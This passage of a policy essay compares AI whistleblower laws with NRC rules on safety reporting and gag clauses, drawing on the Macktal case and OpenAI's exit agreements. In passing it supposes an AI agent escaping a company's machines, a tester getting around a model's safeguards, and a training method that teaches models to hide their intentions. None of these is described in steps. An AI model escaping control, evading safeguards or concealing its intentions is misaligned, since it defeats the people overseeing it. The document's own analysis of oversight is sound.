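The engineer would have a fairly strong claim, because the manager had done nothing by the time the engineer wrote to the attorney general. The company might say it had put the problem on a list, and might also dispute whether a break-in at a private company endangers the public. But the warning was specific, because it identified particular machines and a possible way out of them.

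Sayidali and colleagues say the defense-bill version added contractors, but the original bill already lists independent contractors, former contractors, and former employees.

The House's draft Great American AI Act covers the same people. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, which would leave out a danger that breaks no law. But it also protects disclosures that fall under two paragraphs of the statute on government employees. One of those paragraphs contains the "substantial and specific danger" standard and doesn't mention the employer's response, so the draft may protect the engineer better than Grassley's bill. However, Congress wrote those paragraphs for civil servants, and a court would have to work out how they apply to a private company. An engineer who read the draft without a lawyer might not realize that it includes this protection.

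### Any safety concern held in good faith

The NRC expects nuclear companies to welcome safety concerns even when they involve no violation or large danger. A law could protect AI employees who raise the same range of concerns, provided they are honest. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the expert panel advising California recommended something close to this in June 2025. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect workers who report safety hazards.

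Illinois already has a general law that protects employees in any industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, according to LawAI's guide to designing AI whistleblower laws. The employee's reasons for that belief don't have to convince a judge, although the danger must still be substantial.

If the law protected any good-faith concern, the engineer would have been safe from the first conversation with the manager.

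| Standard | Example | Belief required | Who is covered | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of law | Section 1102.5 | Reasonable cause | All employees | Probably unprotected |
| Breach of the framework, or a false statement about it | SB 53 with section 1102.5 | Reasonable cause | All employees | Depends on what the company promised |
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Uncertain |
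| Substantial and specific danger | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Probably protected |
| Any safety concern | A law modeled on the NRC's expectation | Good faith | Employees, including contractors' employees | Protected |

### Contractors and outside evaluators

The engineer's chances would be worse if they worked for a contractor. The nuclear rule covers contractors' employees, but legislators removed contractors, board members and corporate officers from SB 53 in early September 2025. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that frontier developers frequently use them for safety testing. A contractor who had worked full time for one company for years might persuade a court that they were an employee.

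The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would solve this problem for independent contractors, but not for researchers at outside organizations that evaluate models. These researchers often work under a partnership between their organization and the developer, with no contract of their own. They may see a developer publish only the favorable results, or release a model despite alarming ones. Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, the bill would not protect them against the developer. The bill would seem to stop their own organization from firing them, since it defines an employer as anyone who pays a person for work. But the developer could still deny a particular researcher access to its next model, and an organization that depends on the developer for access has reason to keep that researcher quiet.

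Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. As a warning, they cite a financial law that protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary, and Congress amended it in 2010. Writing the AI definition correctly the first time would be easier than amending it later.

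### How broad the protection should be

SB 53's critics think it covers too few people and dangers. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The law requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career may well read it as Rosenberg does. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for requiring an internal reporting channel and notices that tell employees their rights.

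Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrowing. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people could use the protections, many more would use them unfairly against companies, and that he took the developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. LawAI favors stronger protection but gives more concrete reasons for limits. It argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Public reports about a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

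These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but less so to limit what it may be about. SB 53 and the federal bills protect disclosures to managers and government officials, and the federal bills also protect disclosures to Congress. None of them protects an employee who goes to a newspaper or a competitor. A legislature could therefore protect many more kinds of concern without expanding who may receive secrets. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when other channels have failed, and the fear of leaks is a stronger objection to that proposal.

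The risk of speculative reports is a better argument against a broad definition. An official who receives many reports about the distant future might overlook one about next week's release. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs might also file a safety concern to make dismissal harder. The nuclear record is fairly reassuring about volume, since workers take nearly all their reports to the company and few to the NRC. But AI developers may generate more reports per employee, because some of their staff think the whole industry is dangerous. California will soon have some evidence, because its attorney general must report annually to the legislature on covered employees' disclosures, starting in January 2027.

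A sensible law could set different standards for internal and external reports. Inside the company, it could protect any safety concern that an employee raises honestly, since a mistaken concern does little harm there and the people who hear it are already entitled to know the company's secrets. For reports to the government, it could require the employee to reasonably believe that there is a substantial and specific danger, or that the company has broken the law or its own framework. The law should cover contractors and outside evaluators, and it should not make protection depend on how the company responded. The engineer would then have been protected both when talking to the manager and when writing to the attorney general, even if no agent had ever got out.

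## Removing contract terms that silence employees

An employee may have a legal right to warn the government and also have signed a contract promising not to. LawAI points out that a confidentiality agreement can keep people quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because they can't be sure how the court will rule. But gag clauses are easier to find than most other causes of a chilled workplace, since an inspector can read the contract.

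The NRC has banned gag clauses since 1990. Under 10 CFR 50.7(f), no agreement affecting a person's pay or conditions of employment may contain a provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity, such as telling the NRC about a possible violation. The ban also covers settlements of retaliation complaints, and the NRC wrote it in response to one such settlement.

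### Joseph Macktal's settlement

Joseph Macktal was an electrician for Brown & Root, the company building the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. Between October 1985 and January 1986, he took safety concerns to the company's in-house program six times. When the company then wrote him up for absences, he replied that it was harassing him for revealing unsafe conditions and asked to be relieved of his duties until government agencies resolved the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site. He complained to the Labor Department, and on the day of the hearing in November 1986, the judge encouraged the two sides to settle.

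Wisdom's appeals court opinion, *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), sets out the settlement terms. Brown & Root paid $35,000, of which Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. In paragraph 3, Macktal promised not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the plant's safety, and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to. Brown & Root also agreed not to tell his future employers that it was dissatisfied with him. In The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (1989), the company said it had paid to settle Macktal's claim that it forced him to quit.

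The agreement stayed private until 1988. That year, the utility that owned the plant promised a citizens' group that it would try to settle other whistleblowers' claims, for up to $5.5 million in total. When this became public, Macktal told reporters about his own settlement. *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (Taylor, 1990) reports that he also said he had safety concerns he had never raised with the proper authorities.

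*NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (The Washington Post, 1989) reported that in December 1988 the NRC's commissioners said they did "not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulations" in the settlement. By the following spring, a Senate subcommittee was investigating. *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (Korosec, 1989) reported that its chairman, John Breaux, was worried that such agreements restricted what workers could tell the NRC. On April 27, 1989, the NRC's staff told nuclear companies to review their past agreements and to tell anyone who had signed a restriction to disregard it. The companies' first replies revealed more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or doubtful wording.

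Macktal's silence seems to have hidden nothing new. He resisted an NRC subpoena for about three months, and when investigators interviewed him in September 1989, he raised no safety issue that the staff did not already know about. The investigators also found nothing illegal in Brown & Root's dealings with him before the settlement. But this is a weak defense of paragraph 3, because until the NRC heard from Macktal, it could not tell whether the clause was concealing an old complaint or a serious safety problem.

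The Labor Secretary, who had to approve settlements of these complaints, struck out paragraph 3 in November 1989 and left the rest in force. Macktal appealed, and the court held that the Secretary could accept or reject a settlement but couldn't rewrite it. So a later Secretary, Robert Reich, rejected the whole settlement in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). Brown & Root had argued that paragraph 3 no longer mattered because nobody would enforce it. Reich replied that other whistleblowers wouldn't understand the fine points of the case. If they saw that he had approved the settlement, they might conclude that employers were allowed to ask for such terms.

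Macktal's new lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said his client could keep the money and still pursue the case, according to Prevention of Corporate Liability's *Labor Secretary Rejects Settlement Requiring Whistleblowers to Keep Mum* (1993). That gives employers a good reason to leave out gag clauses, because a company that insists on one may pay for a settlement and still face the case. The appeals judge, Heaney, recounted another case in which the Secretary decided that an employer broke the law merely by offering a restrictive settlement.

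### How the nuclear rule works

The NRC received 43 comments on its draft rule, 36 of them opposed. *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), the NRC's file on the rulemaking, records that the agency rejected a suggestion to issue a policy statement instead, saying it had no need to try one first. By contrast, the agency later refused more than once to write a rule on the work environment as a whole. A regulator can decide whether a contract forbids employees to testify without measuring how they feel.

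Many commenters thought the draft was too broad, and some wanted it to cover only settlements of nuclear retaliation complaints. The NRC kept it broad because the companies' replies had included restrictive settlements of ordinary lawsuits in state and federal courts.

Other commenters would have allowed some restrictions as long as the worker had at least one open route to the NRC. The Labor Secretary had just refused to enforce a restriction of this kind in *Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill*. The agreement in that case let the worker bring all his safety concerns to the NRC and only stopped him from appearing voluntarily as a witness in the agency's proceedings. The NRC concluded that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to write guidance separating good restrictions from bad ones, so it banned them all.

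Companies also worried about their secrets. The NRC answered that it had rules for protecting proprietary information, and that employers should at most require employees to tell the agency when information might be proprietary. It thought any stricter procedure would probably discourage people from coming forward.

The NRC did make concessions on paperwork. It dropped a plan to make nuclear companies review their contractors' settlements in advance, although it still holds the companies responsible if a contractor breaks the rule. It also decided not to require every agreement to include a sentence affirming the right to go to the agency, partly because a similar sentence had not made the *Polizzi* settlement acceptable.

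One commissioner voted against the rule. Commissioner Curtiss supported it, but reluctantly, because he saw no logical reason to limit it to employees. He argued that if restrictions on talking to the NRC are unacceptable, they are unacceptable in a settlement with anyone. His point matters more for AI than it did for reactors, because outside evaluators often must sign an access agreement to see unreleased models.

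The rule has not eliminated gag clauses. In 1998 the NRC sent companies a notice reminding them of the ban. In May 2024 it cited Holtec over severance agreements at Indian Point, a closed plant in New York (Zambito 2024, *Feds*). At least seven union members had signed agreements that discouraged them from testifying against Holtec and required them to tell the company if a government agency contacted them. The wording itself broke the rule, even though the NRC found no evidence that it had stopped anyone from reporting a concern.

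Inspectors then checked the corrections. According to the NRC's *Indian Point Energy Center Units 1, 2 and 3* (2024), Holtec had rewritten its agreements, trained its staff and prepared a letter telling former employees that they could speak to the NRC. But one revised agreement still didn't deal adequately with the duty to report contacts from government agencies, and the inspectors found similar language in a company manual. Lawyers probably spread much of this wording by copying old templates, without a particular whistleblower in mind. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that even the agency's own nondisclosure form lacked the legally required language preserving employees' right to report wrongdoing.

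### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement with broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million.

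Brown & Root had offered Macktal new money to stay silent about one plant. OpenAI wanted people not to criticize the company on any subject, and it threatened to take away pay they had already earned.

After the news outlet Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI apologized, promised to drop the terms from future contracts and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. No court or agency had ordered it to do so. As LawAI notes, the law that had allowed OpenAI to ask for these terms did not change, and another developer could still ask for them.

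In July 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint about the matter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, that also covered OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. According to NDTV, the whistleblowers alleged that employees had to waive their right to federal whistleblower compensation. The SEC gives people whose information leads to a successful case a share of the penalties it collects, so an employee who waives that share has less reason to risk reporting. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a release from the law firm that had represented Macktal, called the contracts illegal. OpenAI said at the time that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

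Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to the company, he asked how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how each had ended.

No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. The SEC usually investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether it looked into OpenAI's contracts or what it concluded. Either way, other employees know that OpenAI changed its terms under pressure from the press, but they still don't know whether the old terms were legal.

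### What other laws do about gag clauses

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has enforced the rule often, first in 2015 against KBR, the successor to Macktal's former employer.

The SEC's rule covers AI safety poorly, because most dangerous test results don't involve securities law unless the company has misled investors about them. The SEC can object to a very broad gag clause because the clause would also cover reports of fraud. But the company could satisfy the SEC by exempting reports to that agency, and the clause would still forbid a researcher from warning any other agency about a model that helps people make weapons.

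California's SB 53, which deals with AI directly, forbids a frontier developer to adopt a rule or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. An earlier version mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and LawAI warned that it would probably miss individual nondisclosure agreements. The legislature closed that gap by adding contracts, but the ban protects only covered employees. Its wording is also narrower than the nuclear rule's, since a contract can discourage a report without preventing it. A term like Holtec's, which let workers talk to the government but required them to tell the company, might still be allowed in California. SB 53's fines don't apply to violations of this ban or to retaliation.

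Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Grassley's bill in Congress, employees could not sign away the rights it gives them, and a company could not enforce an agreement, made before a dispute arose, to take their claims to private arbitration. The nuclear rule doesn't mention arbitration. An arbitration clause doesn't directly silence anyone, but it moves a retaliation case out of open court, where colleagues might learn that an employee won.

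| Law | What it does about gag clauses | Reports it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.7(f) | Forbids them, including terms that only discourage a report | To the NRC or the employer, on nuclear matters |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Forbids impeding a report | To the SEC, on possible securities violations |
| SB 53 | Forbids rules and contracts that prevent a report | By covered employees, to the attorney general, federal authorities and some people in the company |
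| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Makes waivers of its rights unenforceable and bars forced arbitration | To managers, federal officials and Congress |

LawAI suggests that declaring gag clauses unenforceable may be less controversial than banning them. But an unenforceable clause can still silence an employee who doesn't know it is unenforceable, and the company has little reason to tell them. Reich made much the same point about Macktal's settlement. A ban like the nuclear one works better because an agency can read a sample of contracts each year and make the company correct them before anyone has a concern to report. An AI law could combine such a ban with the bill's term on arbitration.

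### Rewriting a clause

Suppose that an AI regulator had a rule with the same wording as 10 CFR 50.7(f), and that a developer asked every employee to sign this clause, invented for illustration:

> The employee will never disclose non-public information about the company to anyone outside it, or say anything that could damage its reputation. The employee will promptly tell the legal department about any outside inquiry, including one from a government agency. If the employee breaks these promises, the company may cancel the employee's vested equity.

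The company's lawyer might first add "except as required by law" to the contract. That would let the employee answer a subpoena, but not call the regulator about a problem it didn't already know about.

The lawyer could then write an exception for reporting safety concerns to the regulator. This is much better but still too narrow, as the *Polizzi* settlement was, because the exception has to cover all protected activity, including testifying and asking the agency to act.

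The duty to tell the legal department about inquiries would remain, and the NRC objected to the same kind of duty at Indian Point. An employee who must report every call from an investigator can't speak to the investigator in confidence. The lawyer should therefore remove government agencies from the sentence that imposes this duty.

The exception must also override the promise not to damage the company's reputation and the threat to the employee's equity. A report that a model is dangerous could damage the company's reputation, and few employees would make one if they thought it might cost them $2 million.

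At this point a cautious lawyer might want to add that reports must not contain confidential information. That would undo most of the work, since a useful report about an unreleased model will consist almost entirely of confidential information. Under the NRC's approach, the company can only ask the employee to point out what is confidential. The clause would now read:

> The employee will not disclose the company's confidential information to anyone outside it, or say anything that could damage its reputation. The employee will promptly tell the legal department about outside inquiries, except those from government. If the employee breaks these promises, the company may cancel the employee's vested equity. Nothing in this or any other agreement limits or discourages raising a safety concern with the company or a government body, asking a government body to act, answering its questions, or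 testifying. The employee needs no permission to do these things, does not have to tell the company, and will not lose pay, equity or any whistleblower award by doing them. The employee may give a government body confidential information, and will identify it as confidential.

This version would probably pass. The company can still keep its model weights, training methods, customer data and test results from rivals, reporters and the employee's friends, and it can sue someone who gives its secrets to a competitor. It can probably keep the terms of a settlement private as well, since Macktal's agreement also had a confidentiality clause and the Labor Secretary initially objected only to paragraph 3. The company only loses the ability to keep its secrets from the government, and federal law already gives employees some immunity when they reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence.

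Under the revised clause, a former employee could still lose their equity for telling a newspaper that the company's safety testing was poor, even if everything they said was already public. OpenAI could have put the second paragraph into its exit agreements while keeping the lifelong ban on criticism that Kokotajlo refused to accept.

### Criticism in public

In 1989, a commenter asked the NRC to ban all restrictions on whom employees could speak to. The agency declined because it doubted that such a ban would help it much in getting information. That was a reasonable answer for a regulator concerned with the reports it receives. However, the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter also called for the freedom to criticize companies in public.

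Both Macktal's case and Kokotajlo's support the signatories. A rule that protects only reports to government works only if the government responds. In 1988 the NRC was an experienced regulator with a clear safety mission, but its commissioners knew about Macktal's settlement and saw nothing illegal in it. The agency acted only after the press and the Senate took an interest. OpenAI withdrew its terms because of press coverage.

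A ban on criticism also does little to protect secrets. A former employee who calls a published safety framework vague reveals no trade secret. The criticism may hurt the company's reputation somewhat, but any company whose former staff think poorly of it faces the same risk.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping these terms. Opinions in a public statement are hard to separate from the confidential facts behind them, and some of those facts could help people misuse a model. A mistaken report to an agency takes up a few hours of an official's time, while a mistaken public warning can harm a company and frighten people before anyone has checked it. Some employees may also want a promise of mutual silence. Macktal's settlement protected him from bad references, and a company may pay less, or refuse to settle, if the employee can keep criticizing it. Several companies told the NRC that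 its draft rule would make cases harder to settle, although they objected mainly to having to review contractors' settlements.

Most of these objections apply to revealing confidential facts, not to criticism. A legislature could therefore forbid terms that stop current or former employees from criticizing a developer over safety, while leaving ordinary confidentiality terms in force. Under such a law, Kokotajlo could have said that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but could not have published its test results. The law would meet most of the letter's first principle but not the fourth, under which companies would tolerate the publication of confidential information after other channels had failed. The risk of leaks is a much better argument against the fourth principle than against the first.

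Payment for silence is harder to regulate. A departing employee who is offered an extra $100,000 not to criticize the company can refuse without ending up worse off, but refusing is very expensive if the company threatens to cancel equity the employee has already earned. The law should at least forbid such threats. It should probably also forbid paying for silence about safety, since the public gets nothing from the bargain, but more people would disagree with that.

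### Pressure without a gag clause

A company that has removed every gag clause can still discourage criticism, perhaps most effectively through its control over share sales. People who own shares in a private company can't sell them on a stock exchange, and often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. If the company decides who may take part, it can leave out former employees who have criticized it. They would still own their shares on paper, and the company wouldn't need a contract term about speech. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policies on stock sales and would treat current and former employees the same. A law could require equal treatment from every developer, and a regulator could check it by comparing the list of people who owned vested shares with the list of people invited to sell.

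Someone who signed a gag clause years ago may not have heard that it no longer applies, which is why the NRC told companies in 1989 to contact people who had signed one. An AI law should make developers write to former employees too, because many of them won't see a notice on a staff website.

Settlements need a further check because by then the worker may be short of money and tired of the dispute. Macktal said that his lawyers had threatened to drop his case and charge him $12,000 if he refused to settle, though he later withdrew his request for the Labor Secretary to review their conduct. When a nuclear company and a worker settle a retaliation complaint through the NRC's early mediation program, the agency reads the agreement before it closes the case. In its template letter, *ADR Settlement Agreement*, the NRC tells the company that it has found no terms that violate 10 CFR 50.7(f).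 An AI regulator could review settlements the same way in a few hours per case. But the NRC checks only whether the worker can still take part in protected activity, so a settlement that forbids the worker to discuss the concern with the press can still pass.

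## Letting outsiders examine a concern without exposing trade secrets

If a contract lets employees give a regulator confidential information, the company will reasonably want to know who else might see it. Developers' worries about trade secrets have helped justify the narrow protections in California's SB 53. But the NRC has long received reports that contain nuclear companies' secrets.

### How the NRC handles secrets

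The NRC has separate rules for commercial secrets, such as a nuclear company's fuel designs, which a competitor would pay for, and security secrets, such as the times a plant's guards change shifts, which a saboteur could use.

*Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (10 CFR 2.390, eCFR) governs how the NRC handles commercial secrets. The NRC normally publishes its final records, including its correspondence with companies about licenses and violations. A company that wants something withheld must mark the pages, give its reasons, and have a senior official sign an affidavit describing the specific harm publication would do. The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies usually keep such information confidential, whether the agency received it in confidence, and whether it is already public. The NRC may publish even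 a trade secret if the public's right to understand its decision outweighs the harm to the company's competitive position.

The NRC can let contractors or other government officials inspect information it withholds from the public under a protective agreement, and it can close part of a hearing to discuss that information. For environmental reviews, a company should also supply a summary of the general content that doesn't reveal the secrets, according to CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*.

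The stricter rules cover "Safeguards Information", such as alarm layouts, guards' patrol routes and unfixed weaknesses in a plant's security. eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* generally limits access to people who need the information for their work and have passed an FBI criminal records check and a background check. They must lock up documents when nobody is using them, and process the information on computers that unauthorized people can't reach through a network. Because the rules exist to protect the public, a nuclear company can't publish its own guards' patrol routes the way it could publish its own trade secrets. The NRC may go further and classify an unfixed vulnerability, even at a plant that isn't a classified facility (NRC's *Information Security*).

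An employee who reports a concern can't be expected to supply a company affidavit, so the NRC protects these reports in other ways. It keeps them out of its main document system, according to its list of records not routinely released. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), staff may ask the company about a concern in a letter that stays off the public docket, and must leave proprietary and safeguards information out of the database that tracks reports. If someone calls about a security concern on an unsuitable phone line, staff arrange another way to send the details.

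The NRC normally writes to people who report concerns to tell them what it found. But if a concern involves a security weakness that other plants might share, the letter only restates the concern and gives no details of the evaluation or the conclusion. For less sensitive security concerns, the letter gives more detail, and staff may add to it orally if the person is a current member of the plant's security force with normal access to such information. An employee who reports a weakness that other plants might share may therefore never learn whether anyone fixed it. An AI regulator would often have this problem, because many AI safety concerns are also security concerns. It could reduce it by briefing employees in person when they already have access to the relevant information.

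### What an AI developer could lose

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. Someone who steals them needs only enough computers to run the model, and can then try to remove its safeguards, whereas someone who steals a reactor's drawings still has to spend years and a great deal of money building the reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that a stolen model could speed up the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

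Training methods are easier to leak than weights. An employee could describe an important one in a short email, and a rival or a foreign government could use it to improve its own models. News of an unreleased capability is less useful, but competitors learn from it that a line of research works, and attackers learn what to try when the model comes out. A security flaw, such as a way out of a test environment, is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it.

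AI secrets are therefore easier to copy and use than most nuclear ones, so the objection has some force, but less against a regime for reporting safety concerns, because employees can describe most concerns without revealing the weights or the training methods. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) draws a useful distinction between a company's safety process, which might be a trade secret, and its results, such as a finding of substantial risk, which may not be. The paper also says there are few examples of whistleblowers harming companies by revealing trade secrets, and that in those cases the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. At Theranos, for instance, whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood tests didn't work. The paper favors stronger protection, however, and the small number of examples may partly reflect the legal penalties for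 leaking.

AI developers also lack an equivalent of the safeguards rules. Instructions for getting weapons advice out of a model may have little commercial value, so trade secret law may not protect them. Yet publishing them could be more dangerous than publishing a valuable training method. An AI law should restrict this kind of information because of the harm it could do, whether or not the company wants it kept secret.

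### The federal immunity

Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in some circumstances without liability. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, reproduced in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, a person is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file it under seal and disclose it only as the court orders.

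Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that governs confidential information, or refer there to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. Contractors and consultants count as employees. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue an employee who didn't receive it, but can't recover extra damages or attorney fees. The penalty is mild, and the notice may not reassure many people. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements.

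The immunity has several gaps:

- It covers only suspected violations of law, so it may not help an employee who reports a dangerous model that breaks no rule.
- It applies to trade secret law, so it doesn't by its terms stop a company from firing the employee or suing for breach of contract.
- It covers disclosure but does not excuse unlawful access to the information.
- It doesn't cover a disclosure to a journalist or, in most cases, to a private evaluator. An employee might argue that an evaluator who passed a report to the government was an indirect route to an official, which the law allows, but it would be risky to rely on this.

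SB 53 narrows the first gap because an employee can now report a large developer's breach of its own framework to California's attorney general as a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues propose closing the gap by extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare.

Courts have also disagreed about how easily an employee can use the immunity. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, took boxes of company documents in 2016 and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued him. The court refused to dismiss the trade secret claims, because it couldn't yet tell what Loftus had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything besides investigating a violation. It also ordered him to hand over the documents, destroy any copies, and give nothing to third parties without its permission.

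Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the court got this backward. Congress limited the immunity to disclosures to lawyers and officials because both have duties to keep secrets. In return, Menell says, Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending a lawsuit at all. If an employee swears that they shared documents only for a permitted purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence that they did something else.

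In 2018 another court dismissed a claim by the drug company Lannett against a former employee who had given documents to her lawyer. The court noted that Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to pass its secrets to anyone else. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains that employees can use the immunity more easily after they have sued their employer, whereas Loftus was only considering a lawsuit. An AI researcher who has just seen a worrying test result is more likely to be at the same stage as Loftus.

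### What SB 53 lets companies hide

SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Before officials pass such a report to another part of government, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

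The main difference from the nuclear rule is that California lets the developer decide what to redact. A nuclear company has to persuade the NRC to withhold information, and the NRC can refuse and publish it. California could adopt a similar process without making any more secrets public by having an official compare a sample of the redactions with the originals each year. The official could ask the developer to restore text that was redacted only because it was embarrassing.

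### Who could receive a concern

The table lists possible recipients, starting with the one that exposes a company's secrets least. The safeguards are suggestions, some based on the NRC's.

| Recipient | How secrets might escape | Safeguards | Federal immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office | Employees without access to a project learn its details | A short list of people who can open each report, and a record of who did | Rarely needed |
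| Board | Directors may have interests in other companies | Directors with conflicts stay out; the others read files on company computers | Rarely needed |
| Cleared government staff | Hacking, public records requests, staff who leave for a rival | Background checks, isolated computers, an exemption from records requests, limits on later jobs | Yes, for suspected violations of law |
| Licensed auditor | The auditor may also work for competitors | Separate teams, no investments in developers, review on the company's premises, penalties for leaks | Generally no |
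| Independent organization | Weak security, and no legal duty to the company | General descriptions only, unless the company or a law grants access | Generally no |
| Press | A reporter may publish anything | No technical secrets; advice from a lawyer beforehand | No |

The recipients near the top pose less risk to trade secrets, but they are also less independent of the company. An internal office exposes almost no secrets, yet its staff work for the executives whose decision the employee may be questioning. Rules that allowed only the safest channels would therefore fail when employees most needed them.

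Government staff come before auditors because the law already imposes duties on them. But a government office that kept detailed reports from every frontier developer could be a tempting target, since a foreign intelligence service could learn about all of them in a single break-in. The office would be sensible to copy the NRC's practice of leaving proprietary details out of its tracking database. LawAI suggests that if companies remain worried, the law could protect only reports made to a designated government office or hotline. That would protect secrets better, but employees would have no other protected way to report a concern if the office ignored them.

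The law should state clearly that employees may tell licensed auditors where to look for evidence of a concern. An auditor with a right to see all of a developer's records could then check the concern without receiving any documents from the employee.

Third Opinion, an independent service described by Wilson and colleagues, gives AI employees expert assessments of their concerns without asking for sensitive information. For example, an employee could ask whether a certain kind of test result would alarm most specialists, though the specialists couldn't check whether the company had run the test properly.

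### Reporting a dangerous capability

Suppose that a tester in California finds that an unreleased model can help a novice with a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The tester's team recommends delaying the release, but managers decide to go ahead. A first report to the attorney general might read:

> In 18 of 50 attempts, a model due for release on June 20 gave accurate help with a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The company's current model did so in 1 of 50. A tester got around the new model's safeguards in two hours without special access. My team recommended a delay on June 2, and managers rejected it on June 5. The results are in an internal report dated June 1.

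An official could act on the report even though it doesn't name the pathogen or explain how to get around the safeguards, because the difference between the two models is far too large to be luck and the deadline is clear. The official can also identify the internal report by its date and demand it, so the tester doesn't have to copy it and risk a dispute like Loftus's. The law should require developers to preserve such records, since Loftus's stated reason for taking documents was to prevent their destruction.

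| Fact | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, release date and general type of harm | Whoever receives the first report |
| Success rate, number of attempts and comparison with an older model | Whoever receives the first report |
| Difficulty of getting around the safeguards | Whoever receives the first report |
| What managers decided, and where the records are | Whoever receives the first report |
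| Name of the pathogen, exact prompts and the model's answers | A cleared specialist, if the company disputes the result |
| Model weights | Nobody outside; a specialist can test the model on the company's computers |
| Training data and methods | Usually nobody |

The company might reply that the step was easy, or that the model's advice would fail in a laboratory. No one could settle that from the first report. A biologist with a security clearance would have to read the prompts and answers, and perhaps repeat the test. The biologist could do this at the company's office and take away only a conclusion. The NRC's protective agreements serve a similar purpose.

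Some concerns would require more disclosure. If the tester thought a new training method was teaching models to hide their intentions, a specialist would need to know how the method worked, because the method itself would be the hazard. The tester could still limit the first report to saying that the method seemed to have this effect and naming the documents that describe it.

Even this careful report might contain trade secrets, such as the release date, and the tester's legal protection would depend partly on the company's framework. If the framework promised not to release a model with such a result, the tester could report a suspected violation of SB 53 and would have a good claim to the federal immunity. If the framework was vague, SB 53 might still protect the tester from being fired, because the report concerned a catastrophic risk. But the federal immunity might not apply, and the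 company could try to sue over the disclosure. The tester could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but would need a lawyer to do so. The main criminal law on trade secret theft is less of a threat, because it requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner.

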